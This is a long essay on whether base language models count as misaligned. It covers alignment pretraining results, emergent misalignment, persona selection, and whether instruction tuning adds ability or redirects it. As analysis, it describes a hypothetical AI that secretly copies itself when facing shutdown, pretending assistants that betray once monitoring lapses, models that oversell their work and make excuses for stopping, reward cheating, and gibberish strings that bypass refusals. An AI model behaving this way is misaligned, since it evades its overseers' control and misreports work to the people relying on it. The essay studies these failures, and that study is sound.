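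One difficulty for Adam is that anyone who can type into the prompt can change it. A thief with access to a motivationless model can redirect it as easily as its owner can, whereas a model that wanted to help its owner might refuse. Prompts also don't always work. When Chen and colleagues explicitly told Codex to write correct code, the instruction helped only a little.

Trying to give a model a good motivation, as Shah proposes, might give it a bad one, which would be harder to remove from the weights than a sentence is from a prompt. *Aligning Agents, Tools, and Simulators* warns that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback could embed an optimizer in the simulator and erode the broad values it learned from human text. The paper's example of misalignment is a stock-trading system that makes money for its company by insider trading.

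Adam ended the exchange by saying that a model that predicts text when we wanted help is aligned with a stand-in for what we want. He thought this was not ideal but much better than deceptive alignment, in which a system pretends to share our aims. He wondered whether language models offered a way to avoid deceptive alignment by accepting the lesser problem. Whether they do depends on what happens when developers turn a base model into an assistant, because few people use the base model, which has no motivations.

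### The alignment prior

If alignment belongs to the characters, it matters which characters a base model tends to write when someone asks for an AI assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) defines the alignment prior as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when prompted to act as a particular persona. The paper tests whether text about AI in the training data changes this prior.

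The study compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on web text filtered with a list of blocked terms, which removed most discussion of AI, along with fictional villains such as the computer HAL 9000. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1 percent of the data, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI behaved badly in one set of documents and well in the other. Both sets included news articles, research papers and stories.

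The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's present values. The researchers drew some questions from articles and similar sources, and wrote the artificial documents about situations like those. They drew the rest from textbooks and wrote no documents for them. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

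| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had by far the largest effect, and that effect carried over to the textbook questions, so the model probably hadn't only memorized answers. The documents about bad behaviour had a small effect that didn't carry over.

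With two options, a model that chose at random would pick the misaligned one half the time. So would a model that always chose the first option, because the researchers averaged over both orders. A rate of 45 or 51 percent may therefore come from a model that doesn't consistently predict how an AI would behave, and doesn't necessarily mean that ordinary web text teaches models to predict misaligned behavior from AIs. The filtered model's 31 percent does suggest that discussion of AI makes models choose the misaligned option more often, but Tice and colleagues could train each model only once, so they don't know how much the rates would vary between runs.

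They then gave all four models the same instruction tuning, which included examples of safe behaviour. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, against 9 percent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The artificial documents didn't have to be present from the start. When a tenth as many were added, and only in the last 1 percent of base-model training, the rate of misaligned actions after instruction tuning was 15.2 percent, compared with 13.2 percent when they were present throughout.

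After instruction tuning, the model that had read about badly behaved AI did better than the ordinary one, which is evidence against the simple idea that models become whatever they read about. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. They also warn that their instruction tuning was simpler than what leading companies use, and that choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world.

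All four base models had the same design and objective, and there is no sign that the one that chose well was a better predictor. They differed in how they had learned to predict an AI would behave. This supports Janus's claim that prediction is compatible with characters of any kind. But it also suggests that a neutral predictor can't be sharply separated from the good or bad characters it writes. A leaning towards one sort of AI assistant is stored in the weights before anyone writes a prompt, so it is a property of the predictor, even if the predictor has no aims.

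### Emergent misalignment

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, applies the idea to finished assistants. It proposes that a model learns to produce many characters in pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a person using a chatbot is mostly dealing with this character.

Much of their evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad outputs makes it behave badly in many other situations. Betley and colleagues, who named the effect, trained a model to answer simple coding requests with insecure code. The model then expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world, although the training examples mentioned neither.

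Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would answer that way. Someone who inserts security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious, or at least not a competent and ethical assistant, and malicious people do other bad things too. This is much like inferring a careless author from buggy code in a prompt, except that training stores the conclusion in the weights, so it carries over to new prompts. Even a harmless question may then get a reply from the malicious character, which weakens Adam's case for correctability by default once developers begin to train a base model further.

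A variation on the experiment supports the explanation. If the training examples are the same except that the user explicitly asks for insecure code, the model doesn't become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. In another experiment, training a model to use archaic bird names led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer who used those names might have done.

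Wang and colleagues found further evidence inside GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, where a pattern of activity largely controlled the model's emergent misalignment. The model behaved worse when they strengthened the pattern and better when they suppressed it. The pattern was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents.

These results fit the simulator account well but don't require all of it. The network might have a general representation of bad behaviour that training on insecure code strengthens, with no character involved. The bird names are harder to explain this way because there is nothing bad about them, though a general representation of the nineteenth century would explain them. The two explanations may be compatible. Marks and colleagues describe work in which Chen and colleagues found that a representation of evil broke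 down into more specific ones for things like insults and psychological manipulation, and a character may be little more than a collection of such representations.

Tice and colleagues also tried to use their documents about well-behaved AI to protect models from emergent misalignment, but it didn't work. If narrow training works by changing which character the model predicts, a strong prior toward a good AI should offer some resistance. The failure doesn't rule out this explanation, because thousands of bad examples could overwhelm almost any prior. But it does show that a good prior can survive ordinary instruction tuning without making a model robust to bad training.

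No one has to choose bad examples on purpose, either. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* notes that models have become misaligned in this way just because they found ways to cheat their rewards during training.

### How much an assistant inherits

Other evidence suggests that assistants keep much of what base models learn. Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a private thought about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model finished the sentence by saying the goal was to make paperclips. They think it extremely implausible that any part of its later training rewarded an interest in paperclips, but paperclips are a standard example in writing about AI takeover. The model seems to have continued the thought as a stock character from that writing would. Lu and colleagues found a direction in assistants' internal activity that corresponds to being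 an assistant. They found the same direction in the base versions of the models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

Some model behaviour doesn't resemble that of any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Certain strings of near-gibberish can make models comply with harmful requests, though it's hard to imagine such a string persuading a person. Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to a network simulating the Assistant badly. They may be right, but an account that counts human-like behaviour as support and attributes the rest to poor simulation is hard to refute. They do say that text serving some purpose other than portraying the character, such as messages hidden in a character's dialogue, would count against their account.

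Reinforcement learning may also produce behaviour that depends less on pretraining. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes assistants that oversell their work and invent nonsensical excuses for stopping before they finish a task. The observations come mostly from using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on difficult tasks. Many people behave like this, so the models could have learned it from them, but we would also expect it from training that rewarded the appearance of success. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Anthropic's essay *The persona selection model* combines these explanations. The commenter imagines a harmless pretrained model that can simulate any author, and predicts that large amounts of reinforcement learning will distort the existing character instead of switching to a new one.

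Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of the model's behavior the Assistant explains. On one view they discuss, the network is a "shoggoth", a monster that plays the Assistant for reasons of its own. On another, it is more like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no purposes. This resembles the disagreement between the agent view and Janus's, but the model has now been rewarded in training for the consequences of what it writes, so Janus's best argument against the agent view, that a base model's outputs never affect its training, no longer applies.

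### When an accurate prediction is unsafe

Suppose a company connects a base model to its servers. The prompt describes an AI system that manages the servers and has just learned that its operators plan to shut it down. Suppose that in 30 percent of the documents that begin like this, the AI secretly copies itself to another machine. A model that matches its data perfectly will write the copying command 30 percent of the time, and the company's software will carry it out. Improving the model's predictions won't lower that rate, because 30 percent already gives the lowest loss.

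If a model accurately predicts what an untrustworthy AI would write, its output is untrustworthy too, and it makes no difference to the company whether anything in the network wanted to escape. Janus accepts this, citing another writer's point that a model's actions can amount to those of an agent that kills you even if the model doesn't care about their consequences. So a base model that has no aims and predicts perfectly may still be unsafe to use.

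Asking a model for advice raises the same problem in a less obvious form. Janus mentions the idea of asking a future model to predict a solution to the alignment problem from 2,000 years ahead, but doubts that this would be the best use of a model with limited power. An accurate predictor would also have to account for who would be writing 2,000 years from now. If it assigns a substantial probability to hostile AI systems having taken over from humans by then, it should sometimes write the sort of paper that such a system would want us to read.

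A defender of base models can reply that the prompt and the data explain all this. The company's prompt reads like the opening of a science-fiction story, and the model continued the story. If the prompt had described a conscientious engineer, the commands would have been different. Developers can change the data too. Tice and colleagues did so by adding a small proportion of documents about well-behaved AI, and Marks and colleagues recommend giving models better role models in this way.

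The reply is right about where the behaviour comes from, and developers can use it to decide what to fix. But better prompts may not be enough to fix it, because a system that works for hours fills its context with emails, web pages and its own earlier output, and the company controls little of that. Evidence of good behaviour may not help much either. If 10 percent of the apparently helpful AI characters in a corpus are pretending, and act exactly like the honest ones until they believe nobody is watching, then both kinds are equally likely to produce a hundred pages of good behaviour. After those pages, the chance that the character is pretending is still 10 percent. If the character then learns from an email that the monitoring software is down, an accurate predictor should give betrayal a probability of about 10 percent.

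Text in the prompt could lower that figure only if a pretender would be less likely to write it. Otherwise, developers would have to change the proportion of pretenders in the data or train the model further. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that changing the data is promising, but their models made single choices between two written options, with no long record of good behaviour to interpret and no servers to control.

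## Whether instruction training adds ability or redirects it

If GPT-3 could not tell that the parent wanted an explanation of the moon landing, its list of further requests was a sign of incompetence, not misalignment. Even the 2021 definition counts a model as misaligned only if it can produce the better answer and can recognise when the user wants it. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether instruction tuning teaches a base model to interpret requests or only changes how it responds to requests it already interprets well enough.

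### Understanding a request and acting on it

*OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T*, a forum post written after the launch of ChatGPT, criticizes OpenAI's plan for alignment research, partly for using the word "alignment" too broadly. The critic argues that any failure by InstructGPT to carry out simple requests shows "a lack of capability and not a lack of alignment".

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind InstructGPT, disputed the critic's account of what "alignment" had meant. The critic conceded part of the point but still held that getting GPT to better understand and follow instructions was capability work. Christiano agreed that teaching GPT to understand instructions improves its capability. But if GPT already understands them and training makes it follow them, he would call that alignment.

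Christiano added that some people would count the first kind of training as alignment too, because "trying to do what the user wants" is ambiguous. The assistant who mishears a date and books the wrong train is trying to do whatever her employer wants, so she is aligned on the reading philosophers call *de dicto*. But the journey she is trying to book is not the one he wants, so on the *de re* reading she is misaligned until someone corrects her. Christiano uses the *de dicto* reading. On the *de re* reading, any misunderstanding would make a model misaligned, so the question about base models has little interest.

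His division leaves out skill at the task itself, which a model also needs. A person can understand a request to translate a page of Finnish, and want to help, without knowing any Finnish. Instruction tuning could improve a model's grasp of requests, its tendency to act on them, or its skill, and these changes should look different in experiments. For example, a fixed prompt can't explain what each new request means, so if one prompt gets a base model to answer hundreds of different questions sensibly, the model must already have been able to interpret them.

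### Better prompts alone

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, ran nearly this test on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. They used 434 short questions on controversial topics, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark. The base model answered each question under two prompts. One contained only the question under the heading "Query", followed by the heading "Answer". The other began with a general description of a helpful assistant and the same three sample questions with answers each time. GPT-4 rated the base model's answers and those of Llama 2 Chat, the instruction-tuned version, from 1 to 5.

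| Model | Helpfulness | Factuality | Depth | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, question only | 2.21 | 2.30 | 1.49 | 37 |
| Base, fixed prompt | 4.00 | 3.64 | 3.18 | 203 |
| Chat | 4.78 | 4.26 | 4.48 | 412 |

The fixed prompt closed about 70 percent of the gap in helpfulness, and 68 percent on a second set of 50 open-ended questions. The remaining gap is harder to interpret, because the chat model wrote about twice as much, and GPT-4 may have rated longer answers higher even where they were no more useful. Length probably also explains part of the gap in depth, of which the prompt closed 57 percent.

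Lake and colleagues then asked whether the base model could produce the chat model's actual answers. They measured the similarity of two answers by dividing the number of word stems they share by the number of distinct stems across both. Two answers by the chat model to the same open-ended question scored 0.34 on average. With the best prompts, the closest of five base-model answers scored 0.33 against a chat answer. On the controversial questions, the figures were 0.36 and 0.31. They conclude that the chat model's behaviour can be recovered from the base model without further training.

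That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The best prompts included a summary of the chat model's answer, so the base model had been told much of what to write. Choosing the closest of five answers also favours the base model. The experiment shows that the base model can write this sort of answer when given the content, but not that it could have come up with the content itself. The result with the fixed prompt is better evidence of latent capability, because that prompt contained nothing about the question.

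An informal example with GPT-3 supports the same conclusion. In *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model*, rpglover64 (2023) asked on the forum LessWrong how tuning had changed GPT-3. Another user, Jozdien, posted a simple prompt that got the base model to follow instructions. The model could answer, but after a few lines it began to repeat itself and make up new questions.

### Small amounts of training

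Tuning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took relatively little computation, which gave researchers an early reason to think that tuning mostly redirects a model. Ouyang and colleagues reported that training on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 to train GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a million billion operations a second.) Together, the two stages used about 1.8 percent as much computation as the original training. OpenAI argued from this that the procedure could teach GPT-3 little that was new and instead "unlocks" capabilities it already had.

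The small scale of instruction training is weak evidence that it only redirects existing ability, since a little training can still teach a model something new. Other results from the same research are better evidence. Contractors preferred the smallest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. The larger model almost certainly knew more and could do more, so a lack of ability is unlikely to be why they liked it less. InstructGPT also sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although more than 96 percent of its tuning data was English. It must have learned to read those languages in pretraining.

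Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on two academic collections of tasks with instructions, using about a million examples from each. The resulting models did about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt, and worse than a model tuned on some 13,000 demonstrations of how to answer the kind of request customers sent. If the training worked mainly by building skill, the larger collections should have had an advantage. But the content also differed, since academic collections are weighted towards classification and short answers, while more than half of customers' requests were for open-ended writing.

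The critic's view fits some of InstructGPT's remaining mistakes. The model did worse when an instruction contained several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, which looks like a limit on ability. But it also hedged on simple questions with clear answers, probably because it had learned to do what its raters liked. The researchers suspected that they had caused this hedging by telling contractors to reward humility.

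Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used much less training in *LIMA*. They tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens in all, without reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the others. People then compared the model's responses to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They rated the model's responses at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65 percent.

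The researchers also checked 50 responses by hand and found that 44 met the requirements of the prompt. The model could hold a conversation of several turns even though its training set contained none, and adding 30 sample conversations made it much better at this. The thousand training examples probably showed an already capable model which of its many ways of continuing a text people wanted, since so few examples could hardly have taught it how to plan a trip, write a letter and give advice to parents.

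Zhou and colleagues designed the experiment to test the superficial alignment hypothesis, their term for the idea that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that later training teaches it which formats to use with users. Their results don't support a claim as strong as "almost all." People still preferred GPT-4's response outright in 57 percent of cases, and preferences among short responses are weak evidence about difficult reasoning.

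*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tests the hypothesis on harder material. It compares a copy of a base model tuned on the 1,000 general examples from the 2023 study with copies tuned on 1,000 examples of one task, either school mathematics or multi-step questions. The copies with task-specific training did far better on those tasks. So learning an assistant's manner isn't enough to make a model good at mathematics. But the mathematical skill may not have been new, because the 1,000 worked solutions could have drawn out an ability the model already had and the general examples didn't elicit.

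### Information that does not reach the answer

Researchers can also look inside the network for information that a base model has but doesn't use. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six open base models with their tuned versions. In one task, the models judged whether statements were true or false, and some of the statements contained a negation. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states identified the true statements almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered badly, and further training corrected their answers.

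This comes close to Christiano's second case, in which the model has what it needs and training changes how the model uses it. But in the four models where Laubrock traced the change, training had altered how the earlier layers represented the statement as well as the output, and in one of them the altered representation contributed strongly to the correction.

Training can also make a model worse at using the information it has. Laubrock gave the same models German texts and asked whether a person or an AI had written each one. Classifiers could again separate the two kinds of text well, but the models could not when asked, and further training made their answers less accurate on average. Extra training on just 2,000 correctly labelled news texts improved the answers for newspaper and textbook material but reversed them for chat messages, so that the model tended to call the human ones artificial.

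### How small is small

All of these arguments rely on a contrast between a large pretraining and a small adjustment. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a way to measure the adjustment. They define the complexity of a task, for someone who already has a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score with the model's help:

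C(T at score δ | θ) = the smallest len(P) for which P, using the model θ, scores at least δ on task T

The length of the program includes any prompt, training examples or altered weights it contains, so prompting and fine-tuning can be measured on the same scale. Under this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

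Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers searched for short ones that worked, which gives an upper limit on the shortest length. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough to get strong performance from models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. Getting the best performance typically took megabytes or even gigabytes for models that had only been pretrained, but far less for models that had been through later training.

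Those two findings support opposite sides of the argument. A few kilobytes could hardly contain a new skill in mathematics, but a few gigabytes easily could, since all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could find no principled point at which an adaptation stops being superficial, so they report the trade-off between length and performance without setting a threshold. The 2021 definition has the same weakness, because it doesn't specify how much less data than pretraining counts as "far less data".

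Length also doesn't measure how hard the program is to find. The researchers count the final prompt or set of examples, but not the search that produced it. Even a very short prompt could be almost impossible to find for anyone who didn't already know the answer.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

Developers now train models extensively on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics. The model attempts each problem many times, and training raises the probability of whatever it wrote in the successful attempts. Researchers disagree about whether this creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

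One common test is to give the base model many attempts at each problem. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small base model got wrong when it always picked its most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. Given 64 random attempts at each, the base model solved all 29. It was right in 23.5 percent of single attempts, so it could sometimes solve these problems before the training. However, the paper finds modest improvements in reasoning when training continues for much longer.

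In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 harder problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Reinforcement learning raised the share it solved in one attempt from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6 percent and the trained model 61.4 percent. This is weaker evidence that training added no new abilities than it seems, because some of the base model's successes may have been luck. Every answer in this examination is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 percent of the time.

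The main experiment is more informative. The base model wrote the solution, except where the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. There, the trained model chose the token. Replacing about 4 percent of the tokens this way recovered 90.5 percent of the improvement. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, was enough to recover 35 percent.

The later choices were harder to imitate. The trained model often writes "Wait" before it checks its work, but when the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" at set points, its success rate fell from 10.0 to 4.5 percent. Most of the useful substitutions were ordinary changes of wording. The base model can write nearly all of a solution itself, but without substitutions at a few points it usually gets the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues warn that their hybrid doesn't settle whether training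 creates lines of reasoning that the base model lacked.

The evidence for new abilities is more tentative. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 patterns of internal activity linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in reinforcement learning and clear by the end. These patterns may be new, or they may have been present all along but too faint to measure.

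*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training creates abilities by improving simple skills until the model can combine them. To see why this is plausible, suppose a task has 50 steps, mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will succeed about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises that figure to 99 percent, the model will succeed 61 percent of the time. Although training only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, it would be unreasonable to say that the base model could already do the task.

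If a model never succeeds at a task, reinforcement learning has no success to reinforce. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this limit and concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens what a base model can already do and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. Developers could keep moving that edge by training on short tasks first and longer ones later. After enough rounds, the model might do things that its base version would never have done in any realistic number of attempts.

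### Simple requests

For ordinary requests, such as explaining something to a child or drafting a letter, instruction tuning mostly redirects an ability that the base model already has. A fixed prompt recovers most of the improvement in helpfulness, tuning on a thousand examples can produce a fairly good assistant, and people can prefer a small tuned model's answers to those of a far larger untuned one. The moon-landing reply therefore can't be excused as incompetence. By Christiano's division, InstructGPT's training was mostly alignment, although it probably also improved the model's understanding of complicated instructions.

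A defender of GPT-3 could still reasonably reply that a base model may be able to respond to a request but have no way to tell that it has received one. The same line could come from a parent or a worksheet, and a person who found it on a loose sheet of paper might not be able to tell either. On this view, a prompt or a little tuning mainly supplies information about the situation. GPT-3's failure then looks less like indifference to the user and more like a lack of information that OpenAI could have put in the prompt. This defence is weaker for Codex, because its prompts sometimes included an explicit request for correct code.

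### Long tasks

There is little reason, however, to think that the right prompt would enable a base model to do work that takes hundreds of steps, such as using tools to find and fix a fault in a large program, even though the model may well understand the request. The evidence for latent capability comes from single answers, and the studies of reinforcement learning mainly concern mathematics problems with one checkable result. Zhang and colleagues stopped every solution at 8,192 tokens. An agent working for hours has to read the results of its own actions and recover from its mistakes, but a base model tends to follow one mistake with another.

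Training for such tasks probably adds ability in any practical sense, even if the model already had every component. When a base model fails at one, the default explanation should be that it lacks the ability. Anyone who calls the failure misalignment should show a prompt or small training set that makes the same model succeed.

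## Whether calling helpfulness alignment weakened concern about catastrophe

Someone can accept that GPT-3 was able to explain the moon landing and still wish that OpenAI hadn't called its failure to do so misalignment. Before GPT-3, people who talked about "alignment" were mostly worried that a very capable AI system might pursue its own aims and cause a disaster for humanity. If the word also covers a model that answers a request with more requests, fixing that model counts as progress on alignment, and people may conclude that the danger of catastrophe has shrunk too.

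This complaint combines several independent claims. Some critics say "alignment" has lost its meaning. Others fear the public now takes it to mean making chatbots inoffensive. The most serious claim is that success in making models helpful wrongly reassures people about dangerous goals. Even if all these claims were true, it wouldn't follow that anyone worries less about catastrophe than they otherwise would have.

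### The word before GPT-3

The critic of OpenAI's alignment plan thought the goal of alignment was to keep AI from killing everyone. In their exchange, Christiano said he first came across the word "alignment" in the work of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who used "value alignment" to mean roughly aligning an AI's utility function (its ranking of outcomes) with humanity's values. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, defined an aligned system as one that "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Christiano thinks MIRI meant this only for systems smarter than people.

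Christiano called his subject "AI control" until 2017, when Rob Bensinger and others at MIRI suggested "AI alignment". They proposed it as a synonym for what Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* calls the "control problem", which is the problem of getting an AI system to act on behalf of the people who built it. Christiano uses "alignment" to mean intent alignment, while Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI used it to mean outcome alignment, which covers all the research needed for advanced AI to have good results.

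So none of these definitions is only about preventing extinction. The critic answered that Bostrom had been discussing existential risk when he introduced the control problem, but conceded that "alignment" had probably never referred only to that risk. The critic still maintained that people on LessWrong had usually been talking about existential risk when they talked about alignment. Christiano replied that Bostrom had also been discussing superintelligent systems, so on such a strict reading, nobody could work on the control problem with the AI that existed then.

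David Krueger, a founding research director at the UK government's AI Security Institute, remembers the history much as the critic does. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026), he writes that people invented the term "alignment" for the hard technical problem in keeping AI from destroying humanity. In his companion essay, *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he recalls that around 2015 researchers broadened "AI safety" to include problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing, partly to make worries about extinction respectable. Others then began to use "alignment" to mean preventing a superintelligence from turning on people. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger called "alignment" the term more specific to existential risk. But a researcher recently told him that they "just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff".

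Christiano and Krueger could both be right, because Christiano is describing what the definitions said and Krueger is describing what people had in mind. The term "public health" has always covered tooth decay, but epidemiologists who had met under that name for years to discuss pandemics would notice if everyone else started using it to talk about tooth decay. OpenAI didn't break an agreed definition when it called GPT-3 misaligned, but it may have changed what people thought of when they heard the word.

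MIRI's reasons for choosing the word "alignment" made such a change easier. According to Bensinger, MIRI wanted to replace its earlier term, "Friendly AI", because it made the problem sound like only a matter of giving an AI good values. MIRI wanted a neutral term with little content of its own. It coordinated with Russell on the new term, but they didn't agree on what it should cover.

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's outcome-based definition of alignment is terrible. He says almost anything might affect whether AI has good results, so people argue about what counts as alignment when they should say which problem they want to work on. Bensinger defends the definition because he thinks researchers need to keep thinking about the results they want, and that any neater technical concept is at best a loose substitute for those results. He says that if there were no word for the idea, it would be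 important to invent one.

The outcome sense of misalignment is so broad that it could include failures caused by incompetence alone. But it also weighs failures by the harm they do, and a list of unwanted essay topics does almost none. Intent alignment doesn't rank failures this way. A model that isn't trying to help with a question about the moon landing fails in the same way as one that isn't trying to help run a power station, and someone has to add separately that the second failure matters much more.

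### When current models became "aligned"

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, originally wrote in his essay *Defining alignment research* that the alignment community caused some of the confusion itself by describing models as more or less aligned. He removed the passage after a commenter objected that the habit began with OpenAI and ChatGPT, and that most senior alignment researchers had been very hesitant to call present-day models "aligned".

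Another commenter then pointed out that Anthropic had used the word this way in a paper published seven months before ChatGPT. The discussion then turned to earlier examples, first OpenAI's January 2022 announcement of InstructGPT and then the 2021 Codex paper. The person who brought up Codex doubted that it was the first.

It may be impossible to say whether the companies or the alignment community started calling helpfulness "alignment", because many people belonged to both. Ngo's later essay *What just happened?* (2026) names Christiano, Leike, Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei as researchers who did the early engineering on human feedback that led to InstructGPT. At least Christiano and Leike were clearly alignment researchers.

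The Codex paper also differed from most later work by using the word to warn that a model was misaligned. Chen and colleagues' definition can show that a model is misaligned but not that it is aligned, so making a model helpful doesn't establish alignment by their standard. Ouyang and colleagues were fairly careful too, since they claimed only to have aligned InstructGPT to a specific group of people for a specific application. Their claim becomes misleading when someone shortens it to "aligned". If the dilution did any harm, it probably came from calling tuned models aligned rather than from calling base models misaligned.

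### Helpful, honest and harmless

Anthropic's first paper, from 2021, set a standard for the broader usage of "alignment". Ngo recounts that its goal was to train a language agent that was "helpful, honest, and harmless", often abbreviated to HHH. The paper argued that researchers once had an excuse for not working on alignment directly, because no capable, general-purpose AI existed to study, but that large language models had removed that excuse.

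The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023) describes how companies applied the standard. Judges chose the response that better fitted it, and the companies trained models on these choices, as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT. OpenAI used people as judges for ChatGPT, and Anthropic used an AI system for Claude.

Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness don't have much in common. A model that refuses every request is harmless but useless, and one that flatters its users may seem helpful while being dishonest. GPT-3's reply about the moon landing contained no lie and hurt nobody, so it failed only at being helpful. An AI system with catastrophic aims would fail at being harmless, but perhaps not until it had an opportunity to act on them. Using "alignment" for success on all three makes it easy to forget which one a developer has improved.

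### Whether the word has lost its meaning

Ngo makes the strongest version of this claim, arguing that the distinction between "alignment research" and "capabilities research" is now mostly meaningless because researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic made AI more capable in the name of alignment. He says the "helpful" part of Anthropic's standard merged alignment with capabilities, and the "harmless" part merged alignment with "ideological control".

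Ngo's main example from OpenAI is WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the internet. He remembers John Schulman, an OpenAI researcher who worked on it, arguing that it could be seen as an alignment project, roughly because a model that can look things up will be more honest. This apparently persuaded several researchers who cared about alignment to work on it. ChatGPT then reused much of WebGPT's code, as well as techniques from InstructGPT. Ngo joined OpenAI in 2021 and saw some of this himself, but parts of his account come from memory or from colleagues.

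Christiano disputes how much this research contributed, arguing that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good dialogue. Ngo replies that contractors preferred a small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size, and mistakenly says that this GPT-3 had already been trained on demonstrations. The comparison was with GPT-3 before any instruction tuning, so it can't show that reinforcement learning achieved more than demonstrations would have. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, has said that building "a real chatbot" required human feedback, which is better support for Ngo's view.

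Even if Ngo is right about the history, the word "alignment" can still be meaningful. Anaesthesia relieved the pain of surgery and also made far more surgery possible, but the meaning of "pain relief" didn't change. Ngo's main claim is that no common definition of "alignment research" picks out work that is reliably good for the world. That claim is about the value of the research, and it could be true even if the category is clear.

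Ngo had earlier proposed ways to keep the distinction. *Defining alignment research* gives special weight to research on a model's worst behaviour, and to research that aims to understand how neural networks work, not just to make them work. The Codex experiment fits these criteria better than the training of InstructGPT does, because Chen and colleagues built prompts to provoke a failure that their theory predicted, while InstructGPT's developers mostly wanted better answers to typical requests. Ngo has since given up on "alignment research" as a rallying cry, but his two criteria still separate these cases quite well.

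The word "alignment" is better described as ambiguous. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) states that alignment is "not about loving humanity" but about "robust reasonable compliance". Russell's value alignment requires much more, but both ideas are definite. One forum writer ran informal Twitter polls on whether an "aligned" AI is one that does what someone intends or one that has good goals, and reported that people were about evenly split. Such polls are weak evidence about the wider public, but an even split is what we would expect if the word had two common meanings.

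Some recent definitions are wider than the one OpenAI used for Codex in 2021. In the explainer *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), Carter Musheno, an intern at the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a system misaligned when its behaviour "diverges from what its developers or users intended". Musheno's mildest example is a model that tells someone to walk to a car wash to avoid traffic, even though they need to bring the car. This might not be misalignment under the Codex definition, since the model may simply have failed to understand the situation.

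But Musheno grades misalignment by its seriousness. The mildest cases are ordinary errors such as hallucinations. More serious cases are those where a model deceives someone or breaks a rule because doing so advances its objective, as models have done in staged experiments. The most serious are lasting goals that are incompatible with human control, which no study has shown in a deployed model. Musheno warns that people confuse these categories, and recommends that a US government centre for AI standards help develop common templates for classifying and reporting them. The word "infection" also covers everything from a sore throat to sepsis, and doctors manage by saying which infection they mean.

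### Alignment as politeness

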